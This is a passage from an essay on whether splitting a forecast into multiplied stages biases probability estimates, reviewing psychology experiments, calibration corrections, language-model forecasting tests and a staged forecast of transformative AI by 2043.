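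The check also works only if the forecaster makes the estimates independently. If she calculates the product first and then makes a direct estimate, she may settle on a figure near the product. The two numbers will then be close even if both are wrong.

### Splitting survival

Someone who makes the case for a catastrophe in stages can also list what would have to go right to avoid it and multiply those probabilities. Soares has demanded such a conjunctive account of survival for AI. In the illustration, survival has a true probability of 90%, so each of six equal stages has a probability of 98.3%. The judge reports 94.4% for each stage and gets 70.7% for survival, which implies a 29.3% chance of catastrophe. When she split the catastrophe itself into six stages, she got a 6.2% chance of catastrophe.

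Her figures for catastrophe and survival add up to 77%, although one or the other has to happen. This 23-point shortfall is a clear sign that the format is affecting her answers. If she estimated each outcome directly, she would say 17.7% for catastrophe and 82.3% for survival, which add up to exactly 100%, so the total would not reveal a problem. In Costello and Watts's model, direct estimates also add up to 100% on average, because the errors for an event and its opposite cancel out. A forecaster's two direct estimates can therefore add up to 100% without either being accurate.

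The list for survival has to be a new one, naming things that must all go right, such as avoiding each of several separate dangers. Negating the stages of a catastrophe doesn't produce such a list. If a catastrophe requires six stages, people survive if any one of them fails, so the negated list gives six alternative routes to survival. The judge would report a 37% chance of failure wherever she had reported a 63% chance of success, and would end up with the same 6.2% risk of catastrophe. A new list can also be incomplete, because people may survive even after one of the supposedly necessary things goes wrong.

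Estimates of 6% from one list of stages and 29% from the other leave a wide range, and the true risk may lie outside it. For example, if the true risk is 1%, six stages toward catastrophe give an estimate of 1.1% and six stages toward survival imply 6.6%, so both estimates are too high. Splitting the scenario both ways is therefore better for detecting a distortion than for correcting it.

### Recalibrating the stages

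The pull would be easy to undo if its strength were known. An analyst could divide the log-odds of each stage's reported probability by 0.7, which turns 63.0% back into 68.1% and the product back into 10%. She has to do this before multiplying, because the correction lowers any probability below one half and would turn the finished 6.2% into 2.0%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, estimated a correction of this form from real forecasts. They used 80 two-option questions from the first year of a tournament on international events, with about 2,000 forecasters. For each question, they split the forecasters by self-rated expertise, then looked for the log-odds multiplier that made each group's median forecast most accurate. The best multiplier was 1.78 for the half who rated themselves more expert and 2.34 for the rest.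 If the forecasters had simply shrunk their log-odds, these multipliers would imply pulls of 0.56 and 0.43, both stronger than the 0.7 in the illustration.

Baron and colleagues suggest that a forecaster who knows she has only part of the evidence is right to stay closer to 50%. Because the others have different evidence, the group as a whole deserves more confidence than any one member. The median can therefore be too cautious even when every forecaster is well calibrated, so the multipliers don't measure how timid each person was. They are meant for the combined forecasts of many people, so they don't justify changing the stages of one analyst's estimate. Baron and colleagues also found cases in later research where the best multiplier was below one, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme.

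They also found a problem with averaging a panel's answers to each stage. Someone whose best judgement is 95% can err upward by at most five points but downward by far more, so the mean will be too close to 50% even if the panel's errors are as often high as low. The median avoids this problem. When a panel multiplies its mean answers to many likely stages, this error lowers the total further than its members' caution already does, whereas multiplying medians leaves only the caution to correct.

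*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that choosing the multiplier gives the analyst an extra degree of freedom, which is a serious problem when there are several stages. The illustrative judge's six figures of 63.0% should get a multiplier of 1.43. With Baron and colleagues' 1.78 the total becomes 14%, and with their 2.34 it becomes 22%. If the judge had no pull and correctly reported 68.1% for each stage, a multiplier of 1.43 would wrongly raise her total from 10% to 17%. An analyst could choose almost any answer in this range and describe it as a correction for bias.

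To avoid this, someone would have to fix the multiplier in advance, using the analyst's record on similar questions with known answers. That is possible for near-term stages, such as whether a company will release a certain kind of system by a certain date. No analyst has such a record for the late stages of an AI catastrophe, and it is unclear whether a correction measured on elections and product releases would apply to them.

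### Setting a minimum

Nuclear safety analysts have tried a cruder remedy, setting a minimum for the probability that a plant's operators will fail at every action in a series. Analysts estimate this by multiplying the probabilities of the separate failures, and the product can be implausibly small. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) mentions excessive splitting and unjustified assumptions of independence as possible causes. One guidance document suggested that the product should not go below about one in 100,000 without justification, since analysts can rarely rule out an event, such as an operator's heart attack, that would make several actions fail at once.

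A fixed minimum would not change a staged AI estimate of 6%, which is far above any such floor, and it can make comparisons worse. Presley and colleagues warn that it puts accidents with two or three opportunities for recovery on the same level as accidents with four or five. It can also count the same danger twice. If two accident sequences each get the minimum of one in 100,000, they add up to two in 100,000, even if both figures reflect the risk of the same heart attack.

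Presley and colleagues think the guidance may originally have been meant as a prompt to look for overlooked connections between the failures, although analysts often treated it as an absolute limit. It works better as a prompt. An analyst who gets a very low product should recheck the conditional probabilities and ask what could make several stages happen together. If she finds nothing, the low figure may be right.

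## Experiments on how splitting a question changes people's answers

Since at least the early 1970s, psychologists have asked people to judge how likely combinations of events are, usually with a single answer for the whole combination. They have mostly found that people rate a chain of events too high. The participants did not work through the stages on paper, so this finding is compatible with Yudkowsky's allegation that forecasters who multiply stages get answers that are too low.

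### Bets that need several events

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single simple event and a gamble on a combination of such events. For example, one bet might pay if a marble drawn from a half-red bag is red, and the other if seven draws in a row from a 90% red bag are all red, with each marble put back before the next draw. The second bet wins only 48% of the time, but the 90% makes it look attractive.

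People's choices suggested that they judged the probability of a combination of events to be too close to the probabilities of the individual events. They overrated bets that needed every event to happen and underrated bets that needed only one. For example, a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red wins 52% of the time, but it looks unlikely to win because each draw probably won't be red.

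The parts themselves seem to have influenced the answer, since a pull toward 50% would have made estimates of the seven-draw bet almost perfect (its true chance is 48%). An analyst who reads a list of six likely stages and then estimates the whole scenario directly may therefore go too high, even if she never multiplies. If she wants a direct estimate to check a staged one, she should make it before she sees the list.

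### Details that make a story more believable

The conjunction fallacy is the error of rating two events together as more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more likely, but 85% of the students chose it. The researchers thought the students judged how well each description matched Linda.

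The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the description to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked people which description they would rather bet $10 on, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics helped more. On a version with a rating scale, 82% of undergraduates made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

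Knowing a subject did not stop people from judging a combination of events more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital physicians descriptions of patients and asked them to rank lists of symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in her lungs, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of physicians ranked the combination of a common and a rare symptom as more probable than the rare symptom. Sixty of the 62 physicians asked said they had understood that a patient with a listed symptom could have others too, so a misreading doesn't explain the result.

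The experiments on forecasts are closer to arguments about AI. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Students similarly gave 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

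In the first case, adding a stage to the story more than tripled the estimate, when it should have lowered it or left it unchanged. But the two figures don't show which estimate is wrong. The second group may have overrated the invasion scenario, or the first group may never have thought of an invasion, in which case 0.14% was too low and the extra stage reminded the second group of something important.

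Tversky and Kahneman favour the first explanation. They suggest that people naturally judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this higher figure influences their answer for cause and effect together. One of their results gives some support to the second explanation. People put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and of the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%, a smaller gap than in the diplomatic question. Tversky and Kahneman speculate that a large fall in consumption makes people think of higher prices anyway. If so, the extra detail matters most when people would otherwise have overlooked it.

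A link between two events also makes people more likely to judge the pair more probable than one of the events alone. In one experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age. The stages of an AI scenario are usually linked in this way, since each one helps to explain how the next could happen.

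Later experiments have repeated the basic finding many times. In *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, 224 participants in four groups gave higher average estimates to eight combinations than to the less likely part of each. The paper counts one of the eight differences as statistically significant although it is too small to meet the usual standard. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* notes that choosing questions representative of everyday life can reduce overconfidence but does not seem to reduce the conjunction fallacy.

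Psychologists still have no generally accepted explanation for the conjunction effect, according to *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*. Proposed explanations include that people judge by the match to a stereotype, misunderstand the wording, or use mental shortcuts that work well when information is unreliable.

### Chains with known answers

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, used chains of events with known probabilities, which made it possible to measure how far off people's estimates were. The Linda problem can only reveal inconsistency, because there is no true probability that Linda is a bank teller. In the study, 29 students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, where 95%, 95%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the marbles were solid-coloured and the rest were striped. The students saw 40 marbles from each box,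 then estimated the chance of drawing a solid or striped marble from one box, and of drawing a particular pair from two boxes. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and they went through the whole procedure twice.

In the first round, the students overestimated the chance of a single result by an average of 3 percentage points and the chance of a pair by 18. More experience helped them rank the pairs correctly, but they still overestimated pairs by an average of 17 points in the second round. In about half of their answers, they rated a pair as more likely than one of its parts.

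The students' average estimates for single marbles were also pulled toward the middle. For the two boxes with 95% solid marbles, they put the chance of drawing a solid one at 83% and 82%. They put the chance of drawing a striped one from the same boxes at 24% and 27%, when it was 5%. These errors nearly cancel in the overall average, which is why it looks so accurate. Some of the pull could come from the distortion that Baron and colleagues found in averages near the ends of the scale.

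Nilsson and colleagues compared two rules for how people combine the parts. One is multiplication, which is correct here because the boxes are independent. The other is a weighted average that favours the less likely part:

estimate for A and B = β × (lower probability) + (1 − β) × (higher probability).

They set β at 0.8. The averaging rule predicted most participants' answers better than multiplication did. Its answer is never lower than the probability of the less likely part, so it overestimates the probability of many chains. The table applies both rules to the students' average estimates for single marbles. The last column gives the averaging rule's predictions, and the students' actual answers will have varied around them.

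| True chances of the two results | Correct answer for the pair | Product of the average estimates | Weighted average of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 90% | 68% | 82% |
| 80% and 50% | 40% | 38% | 57% |
| 50% and 20% | 10% | 17% | 36% |
| 5% and 5% | 0.25% | 6% | 25% |

Multiplying does much better in the last three rows. Over all 40 possible pairs, the products average 27% and the correct answers average 25%, so splitting removes nearly all of the general overestimate. But when both results are very likely, multiplying gives 68% instead of the correct 90%, and the averaging rule comes closer. This is the error Yudkowsky describes, and it would grow with a longer chain. Six results that are each 95% likely have a 74% chance of all happening, but if students estimate each at 83%, the product is only 33%. So the same students could overestimate a pair when they judge it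 directly, even though multiplying their estimates for likely stages gives a figure that is too low.

In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues gave people memory aids for the probabilities of the parts. With these aids, people estimated the probabilities of combinations more accurately and overestimated them less. Multiplying the parts' probabilities also predicted people's answers better. This supports part of Kaufman's defence, since a written list of stages with their probabilities is also a memory aid. But the boxes were independent, so nobody had to revise one probability in light of another.

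The averaging rule can't explain every case. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner whose best time for the mile that season was 4:06. Almost half judged the combination of a fast second half and a finish under four minutes more likely than either event. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so these students must have used the connection between the events in some other way. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links, and concluded that people use different strategies to judge combinations. A single correction is therefore unlikely to work for every chain of events.

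Nilsson and colleagues also tested whether random error causes the conjunction fallacy. If it did, students whose answers varied most when they saw the same question twice should have made the most conjunction errors. The correlation was close to zero in both rounds. That counts against explanations like Costello and Watts's, in which random memory errors distort people's estimates. But the experiment had fewer than 30 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

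### Judging the parts first

Asking people to judge the parts before the whole makes their answers somewhat more consistent. In an experiment in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, 39 participants estimated the chance of each of two events and of both together. Their three answers contradicted each other on 56% of trials. The rate was 62% when they judged the combination first and 51% when they judged it last. They also judged the combination faster after judging its parts, in about 8 seconds instead of 13.

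Three such answers are consistent if

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

Suppose someone gives two events probabilities of 80% and 70%. To be consistent, her probability for both happening must be between 50% and 70%. An answer of 40% would imply a -10% probability that neither happens. Multiplying the two gives 56%, which is within the range.

The product of two probabilities always lies inside this range, however the events are related. If the less likely event happens only when the other does, the correct answer in the example is 70%, and the product is 14 points too low but still inside the range. An experiment that counts inconsistent answers will therefore not detect the error of treating related stages as independent, which is one of the main faults Yudkowsky alleges.

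Inconsistencies appear when people estimate conditional probabilities, as they must for a chain of stages. *Naive probability* (2015) found them in people's estimates for one event, a second event, and the second given the first. For example, someone might say that A has a 60% chance, that B has a 70% chance if A happens, and that B has a 30% chance overall. The first two figures imply at least 42% for B. An analyst can run the same check on a list of stages. If the product of her figures is higher than her overall estimate for the last stage, at least one of her figures is wrong.

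### Splitting an outcome into alternatives

People usually give a higher total when they judge the routes to an outcome separately. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by supposing that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The probability of A rather than B is

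s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Splitting a description into its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, can increase its total support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes familiar ones more prominent.

Suppose someone judges whether a death was natural, with support of 6 for natural causes and 4 for unnatural ones. She puts the probability of a natural death at 60%. Splitting either category can change her answer, even though the evidence stays the same. If she thinks separately of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, their support might be 3, 2 and 3, for a total of 8, and her answer rises to 8 out of 12, or 67%. If she instead splits the unnatural causes and their support rises from 4 to 6, her answer falls to 50%.

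Tversky and Koehler considered whether people treat the researcher's list as a hint about what is likely. To rule this out, they asked each person to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was obviously arbitrary, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Stanford physicians also showed the unpacking effect when they judged a hypothetical emergency patient. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies rather than probabilities, so asking "in how many cases out of 100" should give an analyst somewhat more consistent answers.

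Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples of a category made no difference, while listing atypical ones lowered the estimate. For instance, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* discusses the possibility that people interpret the category too narrowly after reading such a list. The unusual examples may make them think of unusual diseases and forget the common ones, even though "any other disease" includes them.

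These participants gave one answer for the whole list. The total is more likely to rise when people judge each item separately and their answers are added up, but even then there are exceptions, including some in Macchi, Osherson and Krantz's *A note on superadditive probability judgment*. They asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others how likely it was that gasoline freezes at a lower temperature than alcohol. The two average answers added up to less than 100%, probably because most people can think of little evidence for either claim.

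Support theory doesn't predict this shortfall, because its formula makes the probabilities of two opposite claims add up to 100%. Costello and Watts's model doesn't predict it either. The result matters for AI because forecasters often have very little evidence about each route to a catastrophe, so adding routes might raise their total probability less than the experiments on familiar causes of death suggest.

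### Branches that people don't see

A list also affects how much probability people leave for things that aren't on it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied diagrams that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. One group of experienced mechanics saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with seven main branches, including battery, ignition and fuel problems, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided the cases among the branches. A second group saw the diagram without three of the branches. They should have put all the cases from the missing branches under "all other problems", but they put too few there.

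Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later tested several explanations for this effect and concluded that the main one is availability, the tendency to judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to can make the effect larger. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches.

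This experimental result supports the third part of Yudkowsky's charge, that forecasters ignore routes that skip a stage. If experienced mechanics overlook ordinary reasons for a car not to start, an analyst could easily overlook routes to an unprecedented catastrophe. Likewise, someone who lists only biological and cyber attacks may assign too little probability to other kinds of misuse.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was presented as two branches. This is an early example of partition dependence, the tendency for people's probabilities to depend on how the possibilities are divided. People may start by giving each listed option an equal share and then adjust too little. Availability could also explain the result, since two branches give people more reminders than one.

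Suppose a forecaster has to divide 100% among the possible causes of a future AI catastrophe. Her considered view is 50% misalignment, 30% misuse and 20% other causes, but her answers end up halfway between that view and equal shares. With these three options, she gives misalignment 42% and misuse 32%. If the questionnaire splits misuse into biological, chemical and cyber attacks, there are five options, and an equal share is 20%. She then gives misalignment 35% and the three kinds of misuse a total of 45%, which ranks misuse above misalignment.

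Starting from equal shares could also pull the probabilities in a staged estimate toward 50%. Whether a stage will happen has two possible answers, yes and no, so the equal share for each is 50%. Someone who starts at 50% and adjusts too little will give every stage a moderate probability.

### The missing experiment

A fairly simple experiment could test Yudkowsky's charge. Researchers could choose an event with a known frequency and ask one group to estimate it directly. Other groups would split the same event into two, four or eight stages and give each stage a probability conditional on the earlier ones. If Yudkowsky is right, the product of these probabilities should fall as the number of stages rises and end up below the true frequency. If splitting helps people in the way Kaufman suggests, the product should be closer to the true frequency than the direct estimates are.

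Nobody seems to have published this experiment, and the closest studies each lack an important part of it. Tversky and Kahneman added a cause to a forecast, but that also changed the event, because a flood caused by an earthquake is a narrower possibility than a flood. Nilsson and colleagues knew the correct answers but used only pairs of independent results. *The Probabilities of Unique Events* varied the order of the questions but not the number of events.

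A simple experiment with marbles could test the first part of the charge, that people fail to update on earlier stages. The earlier example's easy and hard worlds would become two bags of marbles, one 90% red and the other 30% red. The experimenter would choose a bag with a hidden coin flip and ask for the probability of drawing six red marbles in a row, returning each marble to the bag after it is drawn. The correct answer is again 26.6%. Some participants would estimate this probability directly, and others would estimate the probability of red on each draw, given that all the earlier draws were red. The experiment could also test Yudkowsky's claim that imagined surprises change people's minds too little, by comparing participants who only imagine the earlier red marbles with participants who see them drawn.

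### Experts and events without precedent

These effects are hard to dismiss as students' mistakes, because physicians and professional forecasters showed them too. But an analyst who publishes a staged estimate of AI risk usually knows the chain rule and multiplies her figures correctly, so she is unlikely to rate all six stages together as more probable than one of them alone. The conjunction fallacy is more relevant to estimates people make without stages. A reader of a vivid story about a terrorist group with a motive and a capable AI model may give the whole scenario a higher probability than she would have given the attack alone.

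Results from experiments with marbles or cars may also be a poor guide to how well experts judge a catastrophe. The students in Nilsson and colleagues' experiment had seen dozens of draws from every box, and mechanics regularly find out why a car wouldn't start, but nobody has comparable feedback on the late stages of an AI catastrophe. Weaker evidence could pull estimates further toward the middle, but no one has measured by how much. Most of these experiments also combined only two events, so the 33% for a chain of six likely results is an extrapolation.

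Tversky and Kahneman think that people who judge by imagining scenarios tend to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when it needs a series of likely steps, and to underestimate the chance of a failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. Misuse through a planned attack fits the first description well. Misalignment might fit the second if Soares is right that any of several conditions is enough for a catastrophe. Direct estimates would then make misuse look too likely compared with misalignment. If misalignment instead needs a chain of likely conditions, as in Carlsmith's report, people who judge it directly could overestimate it for the same reason they overestimate the attack.

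## Whether forecasts made in stages turn out less accurate

Kaufman ended his reply to Yudkowsky by asking readers for other examples of people estimating in stages, whether they had succeeded or failed. His own estimate can't be judged yet, because nobody knows whether anyone will ever revive a frozen person. Seven years later AronT, who thinks staged estimates run low, knew of no good evidence for this from actual forecasts. The blogger niplav looked for studies and posted the result on LessWrong as *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed out that the evidence against the method seemed equally weak. niplav agreed and changed the title there to *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*.

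### Estimating quantities

Researchers have mostly tested splitting on estimates of quantities. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students problems with known answers, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students estimated the number directly. The others answered smaller questions, such as the population, the size of families and the share of families with cameras, and the researchers combined the answers. They measured error as a factor, so if the true number is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of 5.

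The split version did worse in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. In one group, the median direct estimate of American tobacco production was off by a factor of 103, compared with 2.1 for the split version. Splitting helped most on the questions the students knew least about. It helped little on the number of American families, which they estimated closely with both methods.

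MacGregor and Armstrong suspected in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) that splitting an estimate into parts helps mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers. They tested this on ten questions with 280 people. The table gives the average error factor for seven of the questions.

| Quantity | True value | Direct estimate off by | Split estimate off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
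| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. It can go wrong when the parts are as hard to estimate as the total. On the immigrant question, for example, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total.

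Who devises the breakdown may also matter. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 students who devised their own with 11 who received a ready-made one. The first group did worse on both questions, although the differences were not statistically significant. People estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe usually have to devise the stages themselves.

She may also find it hard to tell whether the stages are easier to judge than the whole. In *Divide and conquer?* (1993), Henrion, Fischer and Mullin had people estimate ranges for almanac quantities, either directly or through their components. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, these people said the components were easier. MacGregor and Armstrong's own participants felt less knowledgeable when given the split version, even on the wheat question, where splitting helped a great deal. These participants were also badly overconfident with either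 method. Those who split the questions expected 33% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 9% did. For direct estimates, the figures were 39% and 11%.

These results may not carry over to probabilities, where there is less room for improvement. A guess about car accidents can be wrong by a factor of 93 in either direction, but nobody can overestimate a 10% risk by more than a factor of ten. Errors about quantities are also more likely to cancel. A student who overestimates the population might well underestimate how many cigars people smoke, because the two errors come from separate gaps in her knowledge. In a staged forecast, one mistaken belief or a habit of avoiding high numbers can lower every probability.

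MacGregor and Armstrong note that an extreme number can also be very small, such as the one-in-100-million chance that an American will die of botulism next year. If their rule holds for probabilities, splitting should improve estimates for very unlikely events and may worsen them for fairly likely ones. The invented judge in the earlier calculations showed the same pattern, but MacGregor and Armstrong didn't test any small probabilities.

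### Estimating probabilities

*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives a formula for how random error in the parts affects the combined estimate. Whether splitting a question helps depends partly on whether the errors are random. Suppose a forecaster's figures for six stages are each typically off by 10%, independently and in either direction. Her product will typically be off by about 10% × √6, or 24%, so splitting the question would help if her direct estimates tend to be off by more than that. If all six figures are 10% too low, however, her product will be only about half the correct value, as in the earlier example.

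Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*, came closer to a direct test. They asked 36 people to forecast real events, including combinations of events. They also asked for the probabilities of the individual events, some of them conditional on others, and used these to calculate the probabilities of the combinations. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, meaning their percentages were no closer to how often the events happened. They were also no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

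This counts against Kaufman's view that working through the stages improves a forecast, at least for people without training. It doesn't support Yudkowsky either, since Wright and colleagues concluded only that direct judgements of combinations may be as good as calculated ones. Measures of calibration usually count errors in both directions, so the two methods could score similarly even if the calculated products were too low and the direct estimates too high.

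Another kind of split did improve probability judgements. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, asked graduate business students 32 general-knowledge questions. For some of their answers, the students used a related event to break up the judgement. With A as the event in question and B as the related one, the usual formula is

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B).

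Someone estimating the chance that a mountain road will close tomorrow might put the chance of snow at 40%, and the chance of closure at 70% if it snows and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of closure is then (0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.05) = 0.31, or 31%. Estimates made this way were more accurate than direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire.

A staged estimate would include only the 28%. The full formula also counts closures without snow, so it includes routes that skip the stage. Adding more related events doesn't push the answer toward zero, because the result is always an average of the conditional probabilities. The experiment therefore supports splitting a question, but not multiplying a long list of stages without adding the other routes to the outcome.

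niplav's review quotes a 2006 survey of forecasting research, which found that few studies had compared split forecasts with a control group. The survey also cites a warning by Goodwin and Wright that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra judgements tire people out. Both problems could affect a list of thirty risks like Kaufman's.

One commenter on the review thought that sports betting already provides strong evidence in favor of forecasting in stages. A team's chance of winning the World Cup depends on its chances in each match, and forecasters can adjust those as results come in. But sports betting, like Kaufman's conversion funnel, has plenty of data on every stage. Another commenter thought that any benefit from splitting a question might come from the extra time people spend thinking about it when they have to split it.

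### Tests with language models

Language models make it easy to try both methods on the same questions. niplav (2024) gave GPT-4 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved after the model's training data ended. In one version, GPT-4 had to give only a probability. In the other, it had to list necessary and sufficient conditions, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply those probabilities.

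niplav had been 75% confident that direct estimates would win, but the multiplied ones did better. The average logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome was -0.206 for multiplied estimates and -0.439 for direct ones, where zero is perfect. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the actual outcome 81% when it multiplied and 64% when it didn't.

This comes closest to the missing experiment from the previous section, but it has two weaknesses. First, the direct version didn't let GPT-4 reason before answering, so the comparison also measures the benefit of doing so. niplav still suspects that multiplying pushes forecasts too close to zero, but believes that clearer thinking outweighed this. Second, only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as yes, so a method that lowers every forecast can score better without any better judgement. For example,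 answering 30% to every question scores better than answering 50% to every question, though neither requires any knowledge of the individual cases.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, trying 38 prompts on 100 questions with four models from 2024. They compared Brier scores, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), where lower is better. Asking the models to decompose the event worsened the score by 0.007, and asking them to think step by step improved it by 0.011. Neither difference was statistically significant.

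The average forecasts are better evidence about the alleged bias. They were 46.0% with decomposition and 45.3% with the plain prompt, so there was no sign of a downward shift. Decomposition also moved the forecasts slightly further from 50%. But a model can decompose an event as instructed without multiplying any probabilities, and some events split more naturally into alternative routes. If the models weren't multiplying, a bias from multiplication would be unlikely to appear.

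One of the two prompts that significantly worsened scores, in this case by 0.030, encouraged Bayesian reasoning, which means revising probabilities in light of evidence. A careful staged estimate also depends on this skill.

The best recent result in favour of splitting comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. On a subset of these, forecasting subquestions first improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The system used the answers to the subquestions to inform a final judgement of the whole question, rather than multiplying them together. Bosse and colleagues treat this as a form of extra research, which fits the commenter's suspicion about effort.

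A human analyst could do something similar by working through the stages and then judging the outcome afresh. But she might not move far from the product of her stage probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an experiment in which people who had two estimates of the same quantity tended to settle on a value between them.

*ForecastBench* (2024), the benchmark from which Schoenegger and colleagues took their questions, also includes questions about pairs of events. The language models did much worse on these. The researchers hadn't asked people the combined questions, so they calculated human answers from the separate forecasts as if the events were independent. With these questions included, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) had a Brier score of 0.076, against 0.130 for the best model, GPT-4o. Skilled forecasters can therefore do well overall even when someone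 else multiplies some of their figures and ignores any link between the events. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have done better by judging each pair directly, and a shared error has little chance to grow over only two stages.

### A ten-stage forecast for 2043

None of these tests involved anything like the arrival of a new technology over twenty years. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a staged forecast of that kind for an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. By transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already deployed at scale. They put the chance of this by 2043 at 0.4%, while the contest judges put the chance of AGI by then at between about 10% and 45%.

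| Stage, given the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
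| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds", and checked their own for missing routes and for probabilities not conditioned on earlier stages. They had kept the stages general so that few routes would fall outside them. Conditioning had also changed several of their probabilities substantially. In a world on track for transformative AGI, they expected chip factories and power plants to be built much faster than otherwise, but they also expected a higher risk of war and regulation, which lowers the combined probability.

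They thought a total above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities for the individual stages. With ten equally likely stages, each would need a probability of about 79% for a total of 10%, or about 92% for a total of 45%. Their figures average about 58%. Whether 79% is unreasonable depends on the particular stages and can't be judged from the low total.

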